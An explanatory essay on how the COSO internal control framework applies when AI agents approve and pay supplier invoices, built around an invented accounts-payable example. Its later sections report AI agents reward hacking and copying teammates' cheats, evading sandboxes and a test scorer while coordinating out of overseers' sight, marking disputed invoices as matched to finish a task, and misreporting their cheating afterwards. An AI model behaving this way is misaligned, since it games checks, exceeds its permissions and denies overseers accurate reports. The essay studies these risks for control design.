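# The COSO internal control framework and AI agents: which assumptions about people fail, and what replaces them

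## The COSO framework, the law behind it and AI agents in finance

Internal control is the set of routines an organization uses to keep its money and records in order, such as approvals, reconciliations, access rights and reviews. Most US public companies judge the routines behind their financial statements against *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*, which the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published in 1992 and revised in 2013. It was written with human staff in mind. Some companies now let AI agents (systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) record invoices and release payments, but they still have to judge their controls against the same framework.

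COSO is a private body with no regulatory power. Its origins go back to the 1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), following up on the work of the Watergate prosecutor, found that undisclosed and questionable payments by US companies were widespread. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in response, which requires public companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The SEC recounts this in a rule release printed in the Federal Register (2003). More accounting scandals followed, and in 1985 five professional associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives sponsored a commission on fraudulent financial reporting under James C. Treadway Jr., a former SEC commissioner. The commission's 1987 report urged its sponsors to merge the competing definitions of internal control into one, and they published the framework in response in 1992.

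COSO defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management ...", meant to give reasonable (not absolute) assurance that the entity will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO explains in the framework's opening chapter that an organization's people accomplish control "by what they do and say", and the inherent limits it lists are mostly human failings: mistakes, bad judgment, collusion, and managers who override the rules. The SEC had described this reliance on people more bluntly in a 1981 policy statement, repeated in the Federal Register release, which said that the board and top management must make clear that "conformity to these expectations will be rewarded while breaches will be punished".

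Read strictly, that definition excludes an AI agent, which is not a director, a manager or an employee. The natural way to fit it in is as a tool that personnel use, with some person answering for the results, and COSO's own later guidance takes this approach. It is unclear whether an agent can still be treated as a tool when no person looks at individual transactions, and this difficulty recurs throughout the subject.

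### The five components

The framework has five components, each with its own principles, seventeen in all. Internal control counts as effective only if every component and principle is "present and functioning" and the components work together. The examples below come from an accounts-payable department (the team that pays suppliers) with no AI.

| Component | What it does | Principles | Example |
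|---|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Sets standards of conduct, lines of authority and the tone from the top | 5 | The company dismisses a purchasing manager who took gifts from a supplier, and staff know why |
| Risk assessment | Identifies what could keep the organization from its objectives, including fraud and change | 4 | The finance team lists the ways in which an invented supplier could get paid |
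| Control activities | Carries out the responses to those risks through policies and procedures | 3 | A second person approves any payment above a set amount |
| Information and communication | Gets reliable information to the people who run the controls | 3 | The warehouse tells accounts payable what goods arrived |
| Monitoring activities | Checks that the other components work, and reports failures | 2 | Internal audit rechecks a sample of last quarter's approvals |

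### How a private framework acquired legal force

The framework's legal force comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the part of internal control meant to keep the financial statements reliable. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to ICFR as well.

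The SEC wrote the rules for management's side in 2003. Its definition of ICFR borrows COSO's phrase about the board, management and other personnel almost word for word, so federal rules also refer to people. Management's annual report must accept responsibility for ICFR, name the framework that management used, and state whether ICFR is effective. Saying that no problems have come to management's attention is not enough. The framework must come from a body that followed due process, including public comment. It must also be unbiased, complete and relevant, and allow reasonably consistent measurements.

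The SEC found that the COSO framework met those criteria but did not require companies to use it, and named Canadian and British frameworks as other suitable choices. Even so, COSO is the predominant framework in practice, according to KPMG's handbook for companies, *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025). The SEC's 2003 finding concerned the 1992 version of COSO, and the 2013 revision kept that version's five components.

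Two details of the SEC's release bear directly on agents. First, management may not call ICFR effective if it has found even one material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement slipping through. Second, the company must keep evidence that it tested its controls, and inquiry alone will generally not suffice. Asking the accounts-payable manager whether the agent works is therefore not a test. (Asking the agent is presumably not one either.)

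The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, sets out the auditor's duties in *AS 2201*. The standard requires the auditor to use the same framework as management, so a company's choice of COSO also binds its auditor. The auditor then looks for material weaknesses, which may exist even when the financial statements contain no material error. An agent could pay every invoice correctly for a year and the company could still fail the audit of its controls, because the auditor's opinion is about whether those controls would have caught a serious error.

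Section 404(b)'s attestation duty does not apply to companies that the SEC classes as non-accelerated filers, which are mostly smaller, and the SEC wants many more companies in that class. Under its plan of May 19, 2026, described in Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), only companies with a public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would remain large accelerated filers, up from $700 million now. All others would become non-accelerated. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that non-accelerated filers would grow from 51.9% to 80.7% of registrants, and that 26.7% of registrants would become newly exempt from attestation. All public companies would still need management's own assessment, according to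 Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

In a July comment letter, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, argued that the SEC should not adopt the plan in its current form and questioned whether Congress had given it the authority to do so. If the SEC adopts the plan, the managers at many mid-sized companies who chose to give an agent payment authority would also be the only people required to assess the controls around the agent.

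### Who does what

Management is responsible for the controls. COSO describes a chain in which each manager answers to the next level up, the chief executive to the board, and the board to shareholders. In some jurisdictions, including the US, the chief financial officer also certifies ICFR alongside the chief executive. Staff may do the testing under management's supervision, but management cannot delegate its assessment to the external auditor.

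Internal auditors work for the company and test its controls, but they are independent of the people who run those controls. They report on audit matters to the audit committee or the board, have no operating duties, and do not audit activities they recently worked on. An internal auditor who helped set up a payment agent should therefore not test it soon afterwards.

The external auditor is an independent firm that forms its own opinion. The PCAOB's standard lets it use work by internal auditors and other company staff. It can use more of that work when those people are competent and objective, and less when the control carries more risk. An agent that pays suppliers by itself seems to call for the auditor's own testing, though the standard leaves that to the auditor's judgment.

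The audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of management, questions management and meets the external auditor without managers present, but does no testing itself. According to COSO, it is often best placed to act when senior executives override controls. The external auditor has to assess whether the board or the committee understands and exercises its oversight of financial reporting. It would be hard to conclude that a committee had that understanding if its members did not know that software was releasing payments, or up to what amount.

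### What makes an agent different

Accounting software has moved money without a clerk for decades. A scheduled payment run, for instance, pays every approved invoice on its due date. So making a payment without a person involved at that moment does not by itself make software an agent.

Traditional systems and AI agents differ in how they get from input to action. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes traditional transaction systems as needing explicit programming for every action. It groups robotic process automation, in which software bots imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes, with these systems because a bot may contain if-then logic but does not learn, adapt or produce anything that nobody programmed. An agent built on generative AI plans a sequence of steps toward a goal, calls other software to carry them out, and changes course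 when a step fails. Because generative AI is probabilistic, the agent may process two invoices differently even if they look alike to a clerk.

An assistant may run on the same model. It reads the invoice, suggests an account and drafts the entry, which a person then posts or discards. Its output varies, but it lacks transaction authority, which is permission to initiate, approve, record or pay a transaction without a person acting on each one. The payment run has this authority but follows fixed rules. The hard cases for the COSO framework are systems that have both variable output and transaction authority.

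The boundary with the assistant can gradually disappear without anyone deciding to move it. If a reviewer approves every draft without reading it, the procedure still includes a person, but almost no control is left.

### How far companies have gone

Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents have real authority in a minority of finance work. In the first quarter, Forrester, a research firm, surveyed 1,279 people who were responsible for or influenced financial operations. On average, their organizations used AI for simple or pre-configured tasks in 63% of core finance workflows and ran 11% autonomously with minimal human input. These figures are respondents' estimates of shares of workflows, not of money paid, and Forrester published them on a page for Airwallex, a payments company with an interest in the subject. BCG's *Applying Agentic AI in the Finance function for transformative impact*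 (2026), which draws on consulting work, similarly reports that agents can now execute multi-step finance workflows with limited human input, but that most finance functions remain at the copilot stage.

Accounts payable appears to be one area where AI works autonomously. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* reports that enterprises already use AI to do the work end to end in specific use cases, though maturity varies widely between payables processes. Vendors have started to sell AI with different levels of authority. Basware, which makes payables software, offers three levels named Advisor, Collaborator and Operator, and customers move up as the results justify it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*.

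Finance chiefs were much more wary in mid-2025. PYMNTS (2025) found that 11.7% of chief financial officers at large enterprises were using or piloting agentic AI in July 2025. Among these adopters, 43% would grant agents moderate system access with human approval, and none would allow substantial or full autonomy. This survey asked what finance chiefs would allow, while Forrester's asked about workflows, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. They do suggest that by early 2026 agents had, in some cases, more autonomy than any adopter in the PYMNTS survey would allow.

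Companies' internal rules have not kept up. In Medius' *Financial Census 2026* (2026), from another payables software vendor, 90% of finance respondents said that their organization requires human approval of AI decisions. Yet 45% said that their teams often act on AI recommendations without human intervention, so some organizations with a mandatory approval rule do not follow it. Another 46% said that people understand the approval thresholds but nobody has formally documented them. Without a written threshold, a company will struggle to show an auditor that anyone enforced it. According to a figure Deloitte cites, 21% of organizations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

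### One invoice, from receipt to payment

In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million a month and $600 million a year. The agent may release payments of up to $25,000 by itself. Its accountable owner, the named person who answers for its results, is the accounts-payable manager. An error of $4 million or more would be material to the company's annual financial statements. The company's shares are worth enough that its auditor must attest to ICFR.

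Since the average invoice is $5,000, no more than one in five can exceed $25,000, so at least 8,000 invoices a month fall within the agent's $25,000 limit. The $4 million threshold equals 800 average invoices, or 0.67% of a year's volume. At a steady pace, the agent handles that amount in under two working days.

Now take a single invoice, $4,800 for packaging. It arrives as a PDF in the payables inbox.

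1. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the bank account and the purchase order number.
2. It looks up the supplier in the company's master file of approved suppliers, compares the bank account with the one on file, and searches for an earlier invoice with the same number or amount.
3. It compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price) and with the warehouse's receiving record (what arrived). Accountants call this a three-way match.
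4. The match holds, so the agent records the purchase: a debit of $4,800 to packaging supplies and a credit of $4,800 to accounts payable, the company's debt to its suppliers.
5. Because $4,800 is below $25,000, the agent approves the invoice and schedules it for the due date. Had it been $48,000, the agent would have sent it to the accounts-payable manager.
6. On the due date it sends the payment instruction to the bank, then debits accounts payable and credits cash.

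Conventional software could do nearly all of this as long as everything matches. The agent is useful when something does not. Suppose the warehouse recorded 46 cartons and the invoice lists 48. A rule-based system stops and puts the invoice in a queue for a clerk. The agent's response is not programmed in advance. It may email the warehouse, find a late delivery note for two cartons, treat the difference as explained and pay. It may also accept an explanation that an experienced clerk would have doubted.

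In a traditional department, a clerk would have entered the invoice, a supervisor would have approved it and a treasury employee would have released the money, and each could have noticed problems in the others' work. Here one system approves, records and pays. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does not obviously forbid that. Its test is whether transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", and a $25,000 limit looks like a general authorization, given in advance for a class of payments. The company uses COSO to judge separately whether the controls around the system are good enough.

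### COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO released its guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) lists it as one of three documents from this round, with the others covering corporate governance and enterprise risk management. The guidance gives practices for each of the seventeen principles of 2013 and adds a six-step cycle that runs from setting up governance to monitoring.

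Accounting firms describe the standing of COSO's generative AI publication differently. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that it is neither a formally issued framework nor an update to the 2013 framework, and that it does not set required controls or list every risk. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise advises companies to treat it as building on the 2013 framework and "not as a prescriptive rulebook". EY reads it more strongly, as shifting control upstream and "requiring real-time evidence" of how AI shapes judgments.

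KPMG's reading fits the text better. COSO presents its practices as an adaptation of the existing principles, calls its examples illustrative, and says it is not giving professional advice. The SEC's rule also requires management to base its evaluation on a framework that went through due process, and KPMG says the guidance falls outside COSO's formal process for issuing frameworks. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no rule, but it still has to satisfy every principle in the 2013 framework for the work its agent does. An auditor who doubts that it has can now point to COSO's suggestions.

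COSO sorts generative AI into eight capability types rather than by product or vendor, reasoning that product names change too fast. The payables agent involves nearly all eight.

| Capability type | What the AI does | In the payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures raw data from documents and other sources | Reads the PDF invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Cleans, standardizes and combines data | Ties "Acme Pkg." to the right supplier record |
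| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Handles high-volume tasks | Performs the three-way match and posts the entry |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Coordinates and performs multi-step tasks with minimal human input | Chases the two missing cartons, then pays |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts, insights or draft analyses | Little; proposing an account when the order gives none comes closest |
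| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scans activity for anomalies | Flags a possible duplicate invoice |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses large amounts of information | Finds the payment terms in a long contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Supports a person through a chat interface | Answers the manager's questions about held invoices |

The sorting helps because the risks differ by type. A misread scan and a badly chosen sequence of steps call for different controls, and a company that files its agent under "invoice processing" may well examine only the scan. But KPMG points out that a company that assesses capabilities one at a time can miss problems in the handoffs between them, so someone also has to review the process from end to end. Handoff problems are a large part of the risk for an agent that hands work to itself five or six times per invoice.

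Most of the guidance concerns internal control in general, including operations and compliance. For financial reporting, COSO adds a working definition of reliance: management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. A company is relying on the agent if the accounts-payable manager approves postings based only on the agent's matches, but not if staff redo all or a sample of the matches and document their review. COSO expects a company that relies on AI to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. The invented company releases at least 8,000 payments a month that no person has looked at. Unless someone rechecks a sample of them afterwards, it is relying on the agent under COSO's definition.

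## Which of the seventeen principles depend on a human actor

When an agent pays a company's suppliers, whether the company can satisfy all seventeen COSO principles depends on how much each principle relied on the clerk, supervisor or treasurer who used to do the work.

The wording of the seventeen principles gives people only a small role. Fifteen have "the organization" as their subject, the other two have the board and management, and only principles 4 and 5 mention individuals. People appear one level down, in the points of focus, the characteristics that COSO lists under each principle to help judge whether a company meets it. KPMG's handbook prints them for all seventeen principles. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, is a free alternative in which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) adapts the same principles for federal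 agencies and explains them at greater length. It states that "people are what make internal control work".

A principle depends on a human quality if at least one of its points of focus stops making sense or stops working when the actor lacks that quality. Applying this test takes some judgment, but four qualities keep coming up: motive, general competence, independence from colleagues and a lasting identity.

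### What a person brings to the work

Clerks have jobs and reputations to lose, and many take pride in careful work. GAO lists performance appraisals and disciplinary action among the ways to hold staff accountable, and notes that controls can also deter fraud by making detection and prosecution more likely. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 100 of each month's 10,000 invoices. The check reveals errors among those 100, and clerks who know about it take more care over the other 9,900. If an agent processes the invoices, the check still reveals errors in the sample but doesn't make the agent more careful with the rest.

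GAO defines competence as the capability to carry out assigned responsibilities. An agent may well have that capability, perhaps more than the clerk it replaced. But according to GAO, people gain competence largely through experience, training and certifications. Employers can rely on these signs because human skill carries over from one case to the next. A bookkeeper who handles clean invoices well will usually cope with a smudged one or ask for help. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team's AI tool for finding contract clauses was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes. Such unevenness makes it hard to predict from an agent's good results where it will fail.

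Independence matters because colleagues who check each other's work rarely share all the same blind spots or interests. Say 100 faulty invoices arrive in a month and each of two checkers catches 90% of them. If their misses are unrelated, one faulty invoice gets through on average. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same ones, ten get through. (Human colleagues aren't perfectly independent either, since they can collude.)

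The clerk who approved a payment in March can explain it to an auditor in November, but the model behind an agent may no longer be available by then. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's guide, warns that a company may be unable to reproduce a model version that its provider has withdrawn, so the historical record must be sufficient by itself.

### The seventeen principles

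The last column of the table applies the test to the invented company, where the accounts-payable manager is the agent's accountable owner.

| Principle | What the people involved must be able to do | Kind of need | Who has it once an agent pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrity and ethical values | Care about the consequences of breaking the code of conduct | Motive | Staff around the agent |
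| 2. Board oversight | Understand the business and challenge managers | Competence, independence | Directors |
| 3. Structure, authority and responsibility | Hold a defined authority and report to someone | Lasting identity | The owner |
| 4. Commitment to competence | Apply skills to new cases and develop them | Competence | The agent, within limits that only testing reveals |
| 5. Accountability | Respond to rewards and discipline, and still be there to receive them | Motive, lasting identity | The owner |
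| 6. Objectives | Nothing in particular | None | – |
| 7. Risk analysis | Nothing in particular | None | – |
| 8. Fraud risk | Feel temptation or pressure | Motive | Suppliers and staff |
| 9. Significant change | Nothing in particular | None | – |
| 10. Control activities | Check a colleague's work without sharing the colleague's errors or interests | Independence | Nobody, if one agent does every step |
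| 11. General controls over technology | Nothing in particular | None | – |
| 12. Policies and procedures | Carry out a written procedure competently | Competence | The agent, in part |
| 13. Quality information | Nothing in particular | None | – |
| 14. Internal communication | Speak up about a problem, past their own boss if necessary | Motive | Staff, if they see the problem |
| 15. External communication | Complain or raise concerns from outside | Motive | Suppliers |
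| 16. Ongoing and separate evaluations | Judge controls knowledgeably and objectively | Competence, independence | Internal auditors |
| 17. Deficiencies | Explain a failure and correct it | Lasting identity | The owner |

Twelve principles depend on at least one human quality. The most common is motive, which five of them depend on. Principle 12 is borderline. Following a policy doesn't require any human quality, and a $25,000 limit binds software at least as well as it binds a clerk. But one of the principle's six points of focus is that the company performs its control activities "using competent personnel".

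Principle 8 is unusual because it treats motive as a danger. Its points of focus direct management to assess incentives and pressures, opportunities, and attitudes and rationalizations, which are the conditions usually present when someone commits fraud. An agent has no financial pressures, but the people around it may, and it gives them new opportunities. COSO's guidance mentions crafted prompts that manipulate a model and malicious changes to an agent's configuration. Management would miss both if it looked only for a motive in the agent.

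A company can't easily avoid these needs by declaring a principle irrelevant to software. GAO allows that only in rare circumstances, and management must then document how the component could work without the principle. To drop principle 5 because nobody can discipline an agent, management would have to explain how the control environment works without accountability. That explanation would probably name a person who answers for the agent, and so would still rely on principle 5.

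The Green Book's 2025 revision doesn't settle who the actor is when AI does the work. It mentions AI as a risk factor, a means of attack and software that needs controls, and a footnote extends those controls to AI that executes decisions or actions. Yet the document also says transactions are authorized and executed "only by persons acting within the scope of their authority".

### The case that the assumptions fail

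In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) of PwC argue that companies built their controls on the assumptions that humans performed actions, systems enforced rules and auditors reviewed logs. They write that agentic AI "breaks all three at once".

In their example, an unnamed technology company uses agents on four software platforms. One agent closes sales, a second posts the revenue, a third buys outside services needed to fulfill the contracts, and a fourth updates sales commissions. Each has suitable permissions on its own platform, and every access review passes. Nine months later, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin left after paying for the outside services. No platform's controls had flagged a problem, because each platform held only its own part of the transaction.

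The example shows that controls confined to one platform can miss a loss that builds up across several. It is weaker evidence that replacing people caused the loss. Conventional software passing data between the four systems could have produced the same result. So could four human departments that never compared commissions with margins, though someone in them might have noticed. Scheduled payment runs also broke the first assumption long before AI agents did.

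Acciarri and Sullivan's remedies also fit within the existing principles. They recommend an inventory of agents (which helps with principle 7), transactions that staff can trace from end to end (13), segregation of duties judged across the whole chain (10), continuous monitoring (16), and change and access controls over the software that passes work between agents (11).

Uniqus Consultech names four assumptions that AI agents can break. The first is that judgment has an identifiable human author, but if an agent interprets a contract and a person only glances at the result, the agent has effectively made the judgment. The second is that companies can enforce segregation of duties through roles, but an agent that coordinates a whole process can initiate, authorize, record and pay unless its technical design prevents it. The third is that systems are deterministic, but an agent may produce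 different results from the same input. The fourth is that changes arrive through managed releases, but a provider can update a model, or a colleague can edit a data source, outside a release.

The first two of these assumptions concern people, and the other two concern conventional software. Agents are awkward for control designers partly because they lack both the motive and lasting identity of an employee and the predictability of a program. A principle that needs nothing from a person can therefore still be hard to apply. Uniqus lists nine principles that require the most reinterpretation (3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 17), and three of them (9, 11 and 13) depend on no human quality in the table. For example, the points of focus for Principle 9 cover changes in the external environment, the business model and leadership. A new model version does not fit comfortably into any of these,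 though it could change how the agent treats every invoice.

Neither firm lists motive among its assumptions, although it is the most common need in the table. They may think it is already covered, since Uniqus says elsewhere that agents cannot be accountable and that their owners answer for outcomes.

### The case that the framework remains sound

COSO argues that its five components describe what an organization must have in place to achieve its objectives reliably, and that they never prescribed a particular technology. Generative AI "changes the terrain" in which they apply.

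For the five principles of the control environment, COSO's guidance places the duties on people around the AI. Staff follow an acceptable use policy, a board receives reports, a named owner takes responsibility for each tool, employees get training, and those who misuse AI or oversee it negligently face consequences. COSO never requires the agent to have integrity or to fear dismissal. The last column of the table follows the same approach, which works for most principles because someone around the agent usually has the quality it lacks.

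Financial Executives International (FEI), a professional association and one of COSO's five sponsors, takes a similar view in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* It says the COSO framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "remain sound", although neither was designed for AI systems that make or validate financial reporting decisions. FEI sees the gap in the guidance on how to apply them. Its committee of corporate controllers and chief accounting officers has written its own framework with four approaches: human review, performance testing on prepared cases, comparison of several models' outputs, and data analytics to detect anomalies. COSO's guidance describes the same four and adds independent review by a third party.

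### Where the two sides part

The two sides are closer than phrases like "breaks all three" suggest. Uniqus also calls COSO a sound framework. Acciarri and Sullivan aim at controls that stop at a platform's edge and do not discuss COSO at all. FEI, for its part, concedes that AI disrupts a model in which a person reviews, a person approves and the trail is legible. Nobody here proposes to repeal a principle or to treat an agent as an employee. (All four have a stake in the matter. COSO publishes the framework, FEI sponsors COSO, and PwC and Uniqus sell advice on the problem.)

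COSO and Uniqus differ in how much they expect from the people around the agent. COSO calls for human corroboration in proportion to risk, and names an owner for everything else. But reviewing the 8,000 or more payments that the agent releases alone would take about 267 hours a month at two minutes each, well over one full-time job. So fear of blame can lead the accounts-payable manager to set better limits, samples and alerts, but it can't make anyone careful about a particular invoice. Uniqus relies more on technical barriers. It calls for an independent check before any amount the agent generates affects the books. Fixed rules do the check where a calculation can settle the matter, and a sufficiently precise independent review, human or otherwise, does it where a calculation can't. This seems the safer design for payables, where most of the checks are calculations.

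The two sides also differ in emphasis when they discuss whether AI can check AI. COSO and FEI both accept comparing models as a control, and COSO specifies that the models be independent. Uniqus stresses that a failure in a shared model or data source can affect many workflows at once, and that an agent that prepares a reconciliation and then drafts the review memo is producing evidence about its own work.

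In one passage, COSO goes beyond describing a new setting for controls and says that the definition of a "control failure" may need to evolve. A company might set tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other measures instead of judging a control as a pass or a fail.

The sharpest disagreement is between FEI and EY, which both accept the framework. FEI's approach tests outcomes, not the inner workings of the AI. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* treats recorded outcomes as insufficient and calls for evidence, from the same reporting period, of how decisions were formed. In the example of the invoice for 48 cartons, of which the warehouse recorded 46, suppose the agent accepts a flimsy explanation for the missing two and pays, and the cartons later turn out to have arrived. The payment was correct, so it passes an outcome test, but a reviewer with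 a record of the decision could see that the agent accepts flimsy explanations. Outcome testing would reveal this only after the same habit had led to a wrong payment that fell within the sample.

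## Integrity, codes of conduct and tone at the top

A clerk who pays for two missing cartons on a flimsy explanation may lack skill or may not care. Principle 1 of the COSO framework addresses the second problem and calls on organizations to demonstrate a commitment to integrity and ethical values. Companies usually do this in five steps: leaders set an example, the company writes standards of conduct, staff take training and sign that they will comply, managers check whether they do, and the company deals with deviations.

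All five steps work by changing what people want or expect. Staff copy a boss who turns down a supplier's gift, partly because the boss decides who gets promoted. A written code removes the excuse of not knowing the rules. Signing it turns a general rule into a personal promise, and the signature helps the company if it later has to dismiss the signer. Checks make people expect to be caught, and a dismissal that everyone hears about shows that the company enforces the code.

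The prospect of promotion or dismissal doesn't motivate an AI agent. A code of conduct and management's example can still influence it, but only as information, either as text or examples the model is given while it works or as material in its training.

### COSO's reading puts the duty on users

COSO opens its 2026 discussion of principle 1 by stating that "GenAI must operate within clear ethical boundaries". It then proposes an acceptable use policy, which binds people rather than the technology. The policy lists the data that staff may not enter, such as personal and health information. It sets expectations for avoiding bias, limits uses that may be unfair or illegal, and commits the organization to transparency. COSO also wants these values to show in everyday reviews and decisions.

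Training is also directed at people. Most staff learn the limits of acceptable use and when to escalate a problem. In COSO's example of the clause-finding tool, every authorized user completes a training checklist before the tool's release.

In the invented company, such a policy could forbid the accounts-payable manager from using the agent to favor a friend's firm. It would work on the manager much as a code of conduct always has, because the manager can lose their job.

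A policy against misusing the system does not cover cases in which nobody misuses it. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear all held invoices by month-end, a proper request, and the agent marks disputed invoices as matched. No user has broken the policy. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) lists this risk as "goal misalignment", in which agents that put finishing the task first may exploit loopholes or override controls. KPMG proposes treating agents as "privileged system actors", with no more access than the job needs, traceable actions, and a way for people to step in or shut them down. Companies treat powerful administrator accounts in much the same way.

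COSO governs the users, KPMG confines the agent, and neither tries to give the agent integrity. That seems right for anything a permission can block. If the payment system rejects amounts above $25,000, the agent's honesty about the limit hardly matters. But permissions can't control whether the agent accepts a poor explanation, or whether it tells anyone that it never found the receiving record. In these cases the company depends on the agent's conduct, so it needs to know what influences that conduct.

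### Setting an example

An agent does not observe how the chief executive behaves, and the closest thing it has to a role model is the earlier work it can see, such as past invoices, colleagues' notes and other agents' output.

Teammates' conduct can influence AI agents very strongly. Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents and six frontier models, to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

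The cheating also continued after the example was gone. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents have also cooperated to cheat outside such experiments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

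Suppose a clerk at the invented company once split a $40,000 invoice into two payments of $20,000 so that neither needed the manager's approval, and the payments went through without objection. If the agent checks the payment history to see how the company treats this supplier, it finds an accepted example of getting around the limit. Vaid's tasks had automatic checks and were not invoices, so the percentages won't carry over, but I expect the effect to run in the same direction. The company's files influence an agent's conduct more than the tone at the top does. A company would do well to check its payment history for old shortcuts before letting an agent learn from it.

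### Writing the rules down

For an agent, the code of conduct becomes a set of instructions in its configuration, and such instructions do change behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three conditions. The baseline had no rule against cheating. The second condition had a short instruction to solve the exercise legitimately and not search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Auditors then reviewed each of the 1,518 runs.

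Cheating fell by about three quarters, from 33.0% at baseline to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. Those instructions added a list and a threat of failure together, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced cheating. The difference matters because the threat of failure is the closest thing in the experiment to the threat of dismissal.

Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them. Each model tried each exercise only once per condition, so chance could explain a small rise. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Similarly, when staff are told to stop splitting invoices, some start misdating them instead.

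AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read all of each model's reasoning and actions, but it may have missed some instances, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The tests were hacking exercises, which reward the search for loopholes, so an agent that matches invoices may cheat less. Still, better-written rules alone won't prevent cheating, because some models break rules they have clearly understood.

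All five models in the UK's tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives more detail on two of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. Fraud examiners would call this rationalization in a person, and it is one of the conditions that principle 8 tells management to look for in staff. KPMG warns that AI agents may also rationalize one another's inaccurate output.

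### Training, signatures, checks and deviations

The developer trains an AI agent's model, usually long before the company has heard of it, and the company can only add instructions. COSO recommends that companies treat those instructions as governed configurations, with a version history, approvals and a way to roll back. This has one advantage over a training course, because a company that logs its configurations can show which rules the agent had for every payment, but cannot show what a clerk remembered from a course taken months earlier.

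An agent can sign a promise to comply with the code of conduct, but nobody can hold it to that promise, so the accounts-payable manager has to sign as accountable owner. An agent's answers are no more useful on the yearly questionnaire in which many companies ask staff whether they have broken the code. When AISI's testers asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called it wrong less than half the time, The Next Web reports. People lie on such questionnaires too, but they take a risk by lying in writing.

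Checks on adherence find an agent's errors but don't make it more careful, as they can with people. They may still improve the agent's work if the accounts-payable manager uses the findings to change its instructions.

The last step, dealing with deviations, may require companies to keep violations out of what agents read instead of publicizing them. When a company dismisses a purchasing manager for taking gifts, it wants staff to know, because the story deters them. Vaid tested whether rejection has a similar effect on agents by changing only the label on a cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled accepted, and most also copied one labeled rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The rejected label reduced cheating somewhat, but an agent that reads about a rejected cheat also learns how to do it.

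A company that finds a split payment should therefore correct it, keep the full record for its auditors, and remove that record from anything agents read while working. Leaving it in a shared log marked "rejected", as a careful clerk would, could spread the practice among agents. Principle 5 covers what should happen to the person responsible.

### Two tops

A chartered or certified accountant answers to a professional body as well as to an employer. An agent is in a similar position, because its model's developer trained it to follow published rules before the company using it gave it any instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is called the constitution.

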